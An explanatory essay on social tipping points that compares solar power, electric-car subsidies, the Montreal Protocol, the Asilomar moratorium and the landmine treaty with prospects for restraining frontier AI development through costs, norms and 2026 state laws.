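In *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023), Femke Nijsse and colleagues modelled how the world's power companies choose between technologies. In their model, each new solar plant made the next one cheaper, and companies were more likely to choose technologies that were already common around them. Solar power supplied more than half of the world's electricity by 2050 in their simulations, even without further climate policies. They concluded that the world might already have passed a tipping point, but that solar power could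 still be held back by unstable grids, a lack of finance in poorer countries, shortages of materials, and resistance in regions that would lose jobs.

Growth so far fits their forecast. Alkemade and colleagues report that the world added 452 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, which raised the total by more than 30 percent to 1,865 gigawatts. At that rate, capacity doubles about every two and a half years. Solar power met 40 percent of the year's increase in electricity demand, and 99 countries at least doubled their solar electricity over five years.

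China accounted for 65 percent of the capacity added in 2024, according to the same report, although its more detailed figures (277 of 452 gigawatts) give 61 percent. Depending so much on one country makes the boom vulnerable to a change of policy there. But Chinese factories have made panels cheap for countries that did nothing to develop them. Pakistan didn't need an agreement with China, or any concern about the climate, to import 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 and become one of the largest markets in the world almost at once.

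The growth of solar power also creates a balancing feedback that slows further growth. All the solar panels in a region produce most at midday, so the more of them there are, the less their midday electricity is worth. Solar plants sometimes earn only 60 percent of the average price per kilowatt-hour. Batteries weaken this feedback by storing the midday surplus until evening. Their price fell by 84 percent between 2014 and 2024, largely because car makers bought so many.

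The spread of a new technology also doesn't guarantee that the old one goes away. Lenton and colleagues distinguish tipping *toward* an innovation from tipping *away from* the old technology. The world has tipped toward solar power, but total demand for electricity is still growing faster than clean supply, so the world keeps burning coal and gas. Britain has tipped away from coal, which provided about 40 percent of its electricity in 2012 and none since 2024. A price on carbon made coal plants unprofitable while gas and wind supplied electricity in their place, and the owners closed and demolished the plants.

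### When the support stops

The climate scientist Tim Lenton told the World Economic Forum (2024) that renewable energy and electric cars were now spreading by themselves. Even if governments withdrew some of their support, he said, "you wouldn't be able to stop it now". Germany and the United States, two large car markets, offer a test of this claim. Germany had already ended its subsidy for electric cars when he spoke, and the United States ended its own in 2025.

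The German government abruptly stopped subsidizing electric car purchases in December 2023. Its Federal Motor Transport Authority counted 524,000 new electric cars that year, 18.4 percent of the market, but only 381,000 (13.5 percent) in 2024. In 2025 the number recovered to 545,000 (19.1 percent), slightly above the old record. The recovery was partly due to stricter European emission limits, which led manufacturers to discount electric cars. In January 2026 the government announced a new subsidy for households with low and middle incomes.

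In the United States, a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 per electric car expired at the end of September 2025. Buyers hurried to use it, and the research firm Cox Automotive estimated electric car sales at a record 438,000 in the third quarter and 234,000 in the fourth. That drop of almost half overstates the effect, because many people had bought a few months early. But fourth-quarter sales were also more than a third lower than a year before. One quarter after a rush is too little to show where the market will settle, but the drop does show that many Americans would not yet buy an electric car without the credit.

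Norway has also withdrawn much of its support, but gradually, and only after electric cars had come to dominate the market. Free parking, toll-free roads and free ferries ended in 2017, and since 2023 the government has charged VAT on the more expensive electric cars. It cut the exemption further in January 2026. MojaNorwegia's *Norway One Step Away from Another Record* (2026) reports that registrations fell from 35,188 in December to 2,218 in January. Electric cars still make up 98 percent of registrations for the year so far, so the tax change affected when people bought cars but not which kind. Petrol cars remain heavily taxed in Norway, and nobody knows how many people would return to them if the government removed those taxes too.

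Sales held up best where electric cars already dominated and fell most where they had about a tenth of the market. A tipping point would produce this pattern, but the three countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't establish that there was one.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that worldwide sales of electric cars, counting plug-in hybrids, still rose by 20 percent in 2025, to more than 20 million, a quarter of all new cars. But 2025 was the fifth year in a row in which sales rose by about 3.5 million. This growth is linear, not the exponential growth that Lenton described in 2024.

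Under Wright's law, a technology's cost never climbs back, because x in the formula counts every unit ever built and so never falls. If a country abandons electric cars, the world's engineers will still know how to make a cheap battery. (In reality, an industry can lose some of its skill if factories close and experienced people leave.) A country's sales, however, can fall within weeks. If a technology costs 25 percent more than its competitor after losing its subsidy, and its cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of x, one more doubling will bring it to parity. As long as other countries keep buying, losing the subsidy only delays parity. If the country that withdrew was the main buyer, x may never double again.

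Lenton and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, writing that change beyond a tipping point is often irreversible, but that a large and sudden withdrawal of support may be able to stop it. Politicians can also reverse the rules meant to complete a transition. Weak demand led the European Union to move against its own plan to ban new combustion-engine cars from 2035 in December 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Electric vehicles take record 96% share of Norway car market in 2025* (2026).

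### Using AI gets cheaper, but abstaining doesn't

AI has a reinforcing feedback much like that of solar panels, and it favours adoption. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching the model behind the first ChatGPT on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October, according to OpenAI.

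Learning by doing can't account for that fall in price. If each doubling of total output cut the price by 20 percent, output would have had to double 25 times in two years, growing to about 40 million times its starting level. Better algorithms, smaller models, better chips and price competition must have caused most of the fall. But growing use still helps lower the price, because customers' spending, and money from investors who hope for more of it, pay for the research and the chips.

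Abstaining from AI gets more expensive as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a firm pays an employee $10 for a task that an AI system could do equally well for $8. Refusing to use the system costs the firm $2 per task. If the system's price falls to 10 cents, refusing costs $9.90 per task, about five times as much.

The same is true of a frontier developer that stops training. It may handle a second pause somewhat better than the first, because it knows which work it can safely interrupt. But it mostly loses time, and a one-month pause takes a month however many times the developer has paused before. Pauses also have no economies of scale. Making solar panels in China lowers their price in Pakistan, but a pause at one developer may make it more profitable for a rival to continue.

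Powell and colleagues classify options for cutting emissions as "shift" or "avoid". Shifting to something cleaner, such as an electric car, usually spreads through economies of scale and learning. Avoiding an activity spreads mainly through changing norms and imitation, though reducing food waste is a partial exception because shops and households can get better at it with practice. Restraint in AI is a form of avoidance, so it would have to spread through the mechanisms described in the previous three sections, without help from falling prices.

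Lenton and colleagues mention the drop in traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic as a case of avoidance that didn't last. People stayed off the roads because they had to, but driving was still as useful as before, so the traffic came back when the restrictions ended. A pause in AI training could end the same way, because developers would still have their chips, plans and customers.

Technical progress also weakens some forms of restraint. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a treaty capped the computing power allowed in a training run and this trend continued for four years, a developer could stay within the cap and reach a level of performance that would have required 64 times as much computing power when the treaty was signed.

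The rising cost of training does work against the race. Epoch AI also found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, or about 80-fold in five years. Investors may at some point refuse to pay for the next increase. But that would be an ordinary limit on spending, not a cascade, and it would disappear as soon as revenue caught up or training got cheaper.

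### What could make restraint cheaper

Some forms of restraint milder than a halt involve products and services that could get cheaper. For instance, if testing a model cost almost nothing, a developer would have one less reason to skip the test.

Evaluation looks the most promising, because much of it is software, which is modular and easy to copy, as a solar panel is. Once somebody has written a test for whether a model can help to build a weapon or break into a network, other developers can run it for little more than the price of the computing. But the few published costs have risen. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis told TechCrunch that it had spent about $109 on running a set of standard tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2,767 on a set for o1, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. The price per token had been falling for years, but o1 produced many more tokens.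 More capable models also need longer and harder tests, and the old tests stop being informative. The cost that matters here is that of reaching a given level of confidence that a model is safe, and nobody appears to have measured it.

Cheaper evaluation could also lead developers to release models sooner, for example if testing takes a day instead of a month. Testing restrains a company only if a bad result has consequences, and cheaper tests don't reduce the cost of shelving a model that took a year to build.

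The cost of auditing is less likely to fall. An auditor has to read a particular company's documents, question its staff and understand its systems, so each audit is custom work, unlike the manufacture of solar panels. Embedded evaluators are salaried experts, whose pay rarely falls, though standard forms and experience should save some time. The best-known cost figures are forecasts from before the European Union passed its AI Act. The European Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those estimates concern ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications, and a single forecast can't show whether costs are falling.

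Verifying that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model could benefit from economies of scale. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that the records came from permitted training. If a share f of the chips is doing forbidden work and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

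1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips break the rule, inspectors who sample 300 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of chips, so inspecting a stock of a million costs hardly more than inspecting a stock of 20,000. The calculation assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody can forge the records. Shavit's scheme was a proposal, so it included no cost data for plotting a curve.

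Insurance could make caution save developers money if insurers charged careless developers more. Insurers would also learn about the risks from each claim they paid. This works for fires and car accidents because they are common. For an AI catastrophe, insurers would have to guess the probability because they have no past claims to estimate it from. If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 1 in 10,000, a fair premium is $100 million, which a large developer could pay without slowing down. If the chance is 1 in 100, the fair premium is $10 billion, which would change the developer's plans. In either case, no insurer could pay out a trillion dollars.

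Premiums for such risks therefore have no measurable trend, and some insurers don't want to cover AI at all. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. If developers can't get insurance, the risk of a lawsuit could make them more careful. The government might also step in, as it did for nuclear power. Private insurers in the 1950s would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident could cause, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money on top of the private insurance. The law helped companies build reactors, as Congress intended.

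Narrower tools are the closest thing AI has to the electric car, because they give people something to switch to. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it can't write a phishing email or break into a server. If specialized systems could provide most of what people want from AI, people would give up much less by restraining general ones, and the fear of losing cures would be a weaker argument against restraint. Substitutes also helped to end the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

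Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that a small language model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a large one and is good enough for many routine tasks. Their comparison covers one moment rather than a trend, and Nvidia sells chips for both kinds of model. The price series from Stanford does show a trend, but the cheap model at the end of it was a small general model, not a specialized one. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so the cheaper product may depend on continued work at the frontier. Narrow tools could also spread without replacing anything, just as solar panels have spread while the world still burns coal.

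None of these five candidates has a measured learning curve that favours restraint. A government could create the price difference itself, as Norway did for electric cars, by taxing very large training runs and exempting specialized systems. But Norway was taxing other countries' products, whereas the United States and China would be taxing their own most valuable companies, and each would worry that the other was not doing the same. Countries without a frontier developer could impose such a tax far more easily, but they have hardly any large training runs to tax. They do control access to their customers.

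## Rules that spread between governments

A frontier developer barred from selling to the citizens of one small country loses a little revenue and goes on training. If thirty countries bar it, the developer may change its product to keep their business, and another government can then very easily demand the same terms. Governments also copy each other because ministers don't like to be the last to allow something their neighbours have banned.

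### The life cycle of a norm

*Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the spread of an international norm into three stages. In the first, promoters persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. For example, after a transforming experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, Henry Dunant of Geneva helped found what became the Red Cross, which had to convince commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war.

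Once enough governments have adopted the norm, a cascade begins. Other countries follow even if hardly anyone at home is asking for it, because their leaders want to belong and to be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink consider "contagion" too passive a word for this, since the early adopters praise, shame and sometimes punish the others. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit, as with women's right to vote, which few people now debate.

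Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all countries have adopted the norm. They call this hypothesis tentative, and they illustrate it with only two cases. One is women's suffrage. It took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for twenty countries to give women the vote, but about 48 more did so in the twenty years after 1930. The other is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which had the support of 60 governments in May 1997 and more than 120 that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 countries "ratified" the treaty in December, but those governments had only signed it, and most ratifications came later.)

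Neither case is strong evidence for a threshold at one third. Many countries gave women the vote just after the Second World War, when they were writing new constitutions anyway. Canada had invited governments to sign the landmine treaty in December 1997, so a jump that month was to be expected. The better evidence from suffrage is that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, and after 1930 some countries did so without it.

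Finnemore and Sikkink also warn that some countries matter more than others. They call a country critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. For limits on frontier AI, the critical countries today are the United States and China. A hundred other governments, well over a third of the world's total, could endorse a halt to training without stopping any training runs.

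### How the world gave up CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer two years earlier.

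The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs at the time. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Canada, Sweden and the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. CFCs were easier to replace in aerosols than in refrigerators, which still needed them, because a deodorant can use another propellant or a pump.

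CFC producers came to support regulation once they had substitutes to sell. *A framework for social tipping in climate change mitigation* (Stadelmann-Steffen, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes how the American company DuPont lobbied against a ban until it could make substitutes, then lobbied for international rules so that its competitors couldn't go on profiting from the old chemicals. Only a few companies in a few industrialized countries made CFCs, and CFCs were not their only or main product. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) adds that these same companies were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

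The American government also expected to gain. Sunstein reproduces estimates from the Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Treaty with worldwide participation | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |

The estimated benefits came largely from cancers and cataracts avoided up to 2165, so the exact figures are doubtful. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone, so it didn't need to wait for other countries.

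At negotiations in Montreal in 1987, the Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. Poorer countries got ten more years, and from 1990 a fund paid their compliance costs. Later agreements turned the cut into a ban. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the end of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide, and notes that every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol.

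### Why joining paid once others had joined

The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that this kept factories from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling to members from there. The ban also encouraged more countries to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, each new member shrank the market for outsiders, until staying out hardly made sense.

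The formula for the office workers choosing between two programs shows how this works. A worker gained by switching once the share of others who had switched exceeded

p* = (a + t) / (a + b)

For a country deciding whether to join, let *a* be the value of trading these goods with outsiders if the whole world were outside, and *b* the value of trading them with members if the whole world had joined. Both are 10 here. Let *t* be the country's net loss from giving up CFCs, apart from trade.

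With t = 4, p* is 14/20, so the country benefits from joining once countries with 70 percent of the trade have joined. Without the trade ban it would never join, because membership would always cost it 4. If giving up CFCs brings a net gain of 4 (t = −4), p* falls to 30 percent. A country that gains 10 or more from giving up CFCs will join even if it is the only member, and according to the American agency's estimates, the United States was in that position.

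The ban can also deter countries from joining a treaty while most of the world is still outside it, because members then lose most of their trade. The negotiators avoided this problem by having the protocol take effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. If trade was divided in the same way as consumption, any country whose *t* was less than a third of *a* was better off joining from that day.

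Twenty-four countries signed in Montreal, about 15 percent of the members of the United Nations. So few were enough because they included the largest consumers and therefore accounted for much of the market.

Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because restricting trade would have benefited members by protecting their industries from outside competitors. He doubts that a similar threat would work as well for the climate. Almost every product involves carbon emissions, so a ban would have to be very broad, and the countries it hit might retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from simple theory that tying trade to a shared problem can at best produce a coordination game, in which each country is better off joining if enough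 others join. Even in such a game, all countries may stay out.

Stadelmann-Steffen and colleagues count the phase-out of CFCs as social tipping, but prefer the term tipping "dynamics" because they find no single tipping point. Consumers, politicians and manufacturers influenced one another. A frightened public pressed for the aerosol ban, the ban encouraged companies to look for substitutes, and the substitutes made a treaty acceptable to industry.

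The feedbacks were real, but it is harder to show that there was a threshold. If most countries expected to gain from protecting the ozone layer even without a trade ban, many would have joined anyway, and the treaty's quick spread would mainly show that it was worth joining. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable".

AI meets one of those conditions, since only a few companies train the most capable models, but it lacks the others. Frontier developers mainly sell AI and would have no substitute product if they stopped. The United States would also have less leverage in a trade threat against China because it already restricts sales of advanced chips there, although it could offer to sell more if China accepted limits and inspections.

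### Scientists who agreed to stop

In two cases closer to AI, researchers held back from experiments that they were, or might soon be, able to do.

By the early 1970s, biologists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

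Berg later recalled that scientists around the world had complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not occur.

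The moratorium placed little burden on anyone, since it covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months and nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. Most of the people involved worked at universities and depended on public grants. In 2008 Berg noted that so many biologists had since gone to work for companies that the approach would be much harder to repeat.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The halt applied only in Cambridge, so biologists in other cities could continue such work. In February 1977 the council let the experiments go ahead under local rules.

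The second case is mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

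Some of the 38 gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working toward a mirror cell. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. No treaty forbids the work, and no laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium, which the 38 thought was at least ten years away. Researchers still disagree about which work to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them in quantity would also help researchers make a mirror cell.

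The call not to create mirror bacteria is at the first stage of the norm life cycle, and its early success may owe a lot to its timing. No company makes mirror bacteria, so nobody has a share price or jobs to protect. A request to stop building frontier AI models would have been about as easy to grant in 2010.

### A ban without the great powers

The landmine treaty spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of it. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that it spread partly because the great powers opposed it. Their opposition could have helped by leaving the negotiators free to write a strict treaty. The United States wanted an exception for its mines in Korea, and the other governments refused.

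The ban made even governments that hadn't joined feel they had to justify their policies on mines. Finnemore and Sikkink take the American statements about Korea as a sign that the norm existed, since a government doesn't justify what nobody objects to. Members also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

But most members had no neighbour they expected to fight, so they gave up a weapon they didn't plan to use. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed this for the countries bordering Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which can't leave the treaty during a war, declared that it was suspending its obligations.

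The five countries that left are only about 3 percent of the members, but they matter more than that because a promise not to use a weapon counts most where someone might want to use it. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so danger alone didn't decide the matter. The sequence looks like a small cascade in reverse. Each government that left made leaving less shameful for the next, and moving together meant none of them had to go first.

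The landmine treaty could take effect with 40 ratifications from countries of any size, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed countries that made up two thirds of the market. It was also easy to leave, because a member only had to give six months' notice and could then replace its mines if it had a factory to make them. Russia's refusal to join gave members a reason to do so. An AI treaty without China or the United States would be vulnerable to withdrawals in the same way, and a member that still had its data centres could resume training on the day it left.

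The cases differ in how many people had to hold back, what it cost them and how easily others could notice a breach.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Profit or advantage forgone | Visibility of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few producers, then their customers | Small, because the producers sold the substitutes | High, because instruments detect CFCs in the air |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Probably a few hundred researchers | A few months of work | Fairly high, because scientists publish their results |
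| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories so far | Almost none yet | Fairly high for the early steps, for the same reason |
| Landmines | Every army | Small in peacetime, large next to a hostile neighbour | High once the mines are in the ground |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers in two countries | Very large | High for a data centre, low for what it computes |

In 2018 the ozone treaty faced a test of whether violations could be detected. Scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Air sampling cannot detect a forbidden AI training run in the same way.

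Secrecy also defeats the purpose of most academic research, since a biologist who breaks a moratorium gets no credit for a result she can't publish. But a developer that secretly trains a better model can still use it to write software and design the next model. AI therefore looks as easy to restrain as any of these cases in terms of the number of actors, but harder on the other two counts than all of them except perhaps landmines.

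### The AI rules of 2026

American states have moved first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report.

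Two states are far fewer than a third of the fifty, but California is about as critical as a state can be because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A company that has written a safety framework for California can send the same one to New York. Each similar law is therefore easier to obey than the one before, which lowers resistance to the next. Political scientists call the spread of a strict jurisdiction's standards to others the "California effect".

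A later law may be easy to adopt because it adds no new burden for developers, but for the same reason it hardly restrains them. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's milder law.

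California's law requires a developer to follow its own published framework, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer promises in the framework to stop training at some level of danger, the state can enforce that promise. But the developer writes the framework and may revise it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. Because it can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less.

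Illinois has laws that restrict some uses of AI. One, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy by chatbot in place of a licensed professional. Another, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or staff. These laws may protect patients and job applicants, but they don't limit the size of the models that developers can train.

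The *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that at least ten municipalities in Georgia had adopted moratoria on data centres. Such pauses typically last some months while officials write zoning rules. Each applies in only one place, as the Cambridge halt did in 1976. NDTV reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 for a national moratorium, which would stop new data centre construction until Congress had passed safeguards against the dangers of AI. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

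Even a national moratorium on data centre construction would do little about the models that companies are training now, though it would limit how fast AI development can grow in a few years' time. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He is a user of AI, not a specialist in computing supply, but his reasoning is sound, because a ban on new buildings leaves the existing ones running. Developers can also shift computing from serving customers to training.

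| Measure | Status | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No limit on training; developers must disclose their safety plans and follow them |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No limit on training; similar duties to California's |
| Illinois laws on therapy and employment | In force | Uses |
| Local data-centre moratoria | In force in some places, usually for months | Buildings |
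| Federal data-centre moratorium bill | Not law | New buildings, and so later training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Frontier development |

Only one measure in the table would directly halt frontier development, and it is still a bill. Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

They will do so in a friendlier Congress, because the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Investors seem to have taken the result seriously. NDTV reports that on the Thursday of the sell-off the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, Nvidia 9.3 percent, the data-centre company CoreWeave 9.8 percent and the chipmaker AMD 17.3 percent. NDTV attributes the fall to fears of closer scrutiny and slower construction. One day's prices can't confirm that, and AMD fell so much further than Nvidia that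 other problems at the company may have contributed.

A fall in share prices can both help and hinder restraint on AI. Raising money for data centres becomes more expensive for companies, which slows construction before any law has passed. But the fall also gives pension savers and their representatives a reason to oppose the next restriction.

President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. He has given no sign of changing his mind. Hendrix quotes him complaining in September of "a lot of negative forces" behind the calls for caution. The accord he signed with six AI companies that month is voluntary. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he expects no sweeping federal law before 2029, but that he does expect hearings with the heads of AI companies and a fight over whether Washington may override the states.

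In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeds, it could stop a cascade of such laws after two or three states have adopted them. But the states have defenders in both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

The United States and China, the two critical countries, are talking about AI, but so far neither has accepted a limit on training. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

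Such a channel could still help, because a government that learns about a rival's accident from the rival itself is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. They had been negotiating about tests for years, so the treaty owed little to the hotline. Their first agreement to limit the number of long-range missiles came in 1972, when each side had far more of them than in 1963.

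## How to tell a tipping point from ordinary fast change

Some changes are fast only because outside pressure keeps driving them, and they stop when that pressure stops. A slow start and a fast finish, as in Norway's switch to electric cars and the phase-out of CFCs, are therefore not enough to identify a tipping point.

The term comes from the social sciences. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling first used the idea to explain why white families left American neighbourhoods, according to *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025). Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made it popular, and climate researchers picked it up soon afterwards and have since written more than 2,200 papers about it.

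Milkoreit and colleagues (2018) noticed that researchers had begun to apply the label "tipping point" to many kinds of non-linear change in economies and institutions, and that some of them described such changes as desirable or necessary. In the title of a 2023 paper, Milkoreit asked whether social tipping points were now "everywhere", and she warned of overuse. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) also complain that this literature uses the term liberally, in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review that had not yet been peer-reviewed in October 2026.

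Kopp and colleagues object that the term "tipping point" now covers the collapse of an ocean current, the loss of social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. They doubt that such a broad concept explains much about any of these. They would prefer researchers to state separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it is self-reinforcing and whether it is reversible. They see value in studying rapid social shifts, but think the word "point" makes these shifts sound simpler and more inevitable than they are.

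The looseness of the term "tipping point" matters more because the evidence behind it isn't strong. In research on climate adaptation, most of the discussion is still "conceptual or anecdotal", according to *Social tipping points and adaptation limits*.

### Two towns with the same curve

Suppose households in two towns are replacing gas boilers with heat pumps. One town charges a yearly tax on boilers, and its households aren't influenced by what their neighbours do. Each household switches once the tax exceeds its own limit. The limits follow a bell curve with an average of €100 and a standard deviation of €20. The tax starts at €60, and the council raises it by €10 a year.

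The imitating town has no tax, and households there copy one another. If p is the share that has already switched, it grows each year at a rate of

0.85 × p × (1 − p)

Growth is slow at first because there are few households to copy, and it slows again at the end because few households are left to copy others.

| Year | Taxed town | Taxed town if the tax stays at €90 after year 3 | Imitating town |
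|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% | 70% |
| 6 | 84% | 31% | 85% |
| 7 | 93% | 31% | 93% |
| 8 | 98% | 31% | 97% |

A researcher with only the sales figures couldn't tell the towns apart, because the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. But when the council freezes the tax, households in the taxed town stop switching, while those in the imitating town continue to switch without any intervention.

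Even the town where people imitate each other has no tipping point in the strict sense, because there is no threshold: a handful of heat pumps is enough to start the spread. An outside push, ordinary imitation and a real tipping point can therefore all produce an S-shaped curve.

Abrams and colleagues require a threshold for tipping, and they count electric cars as an example. In their comparison of systems, the only evidence they list for a threshold in electric cars is "S-curve". But smartphones, which they exclude for lacking a sharp threshold, also spread along an S-curve.

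### How a tipping point can appear where there is none

Researchers mostly study changes that happened. Suppose 100 campaigns each win over a quarter of the population, and 20 of them go on to win over nearly everybody. If historians write only about those 20, their readers will conclude that a quarter is enough to bring in nearly everybody else, although the other 80 campaigns also reached a quarter and went no further.

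Something like this may have happened with the original example. In the 1950s Grodzins described neighbourhoods that had changed from mostly white to mostly Black, apparently once the share of Black residents passed a threshold. In 2009 the economist William Easterly tested the idea on census data for American cities from 1970 to 2000, which included neighbourhoods that had never made that change. White residents had left mostly white neighbourhoods in greater numbers than mixed ones, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce.

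Another problem is that researchers usually locate the threshold after the change has happened. Every S-curve starts to climb somewhere, so anyone who searches a finished curve for a tipping point will find one. Researchers date Norway's tipping point for electric cars to about 2012, but nobody would have picked that year if sales had collapsed in 2013.

The economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein found a way around this in 2008. For each American city, they used two thirds of the neighbourhoods to locate a threshold in the minority share, then checked whether white residents' departures jumped at the same level in the remaining third. In most cities they did, at minority shares between 5 and 20 percent. Easterly reached the opposite conclusion from similar data, and the best-known social tipping point is still in dispute after half a century of research.

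Outside causes are the hardest explanation to rule out. As Tavoni and Pizziol retell it, one of Gladwell's main examples is the steep fall in New York's crime rate after 1990. He credited a crackdown on minor offences, which made the city feel safer and so encouraged police and residents to behave differently. But crime also fell steeply in American cities that policed differently, so much of the fall probably had causes that New York shared with them. Similarly, when several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, each may have made it easier for the next, or they may all have been reacting to that summer's accidents.

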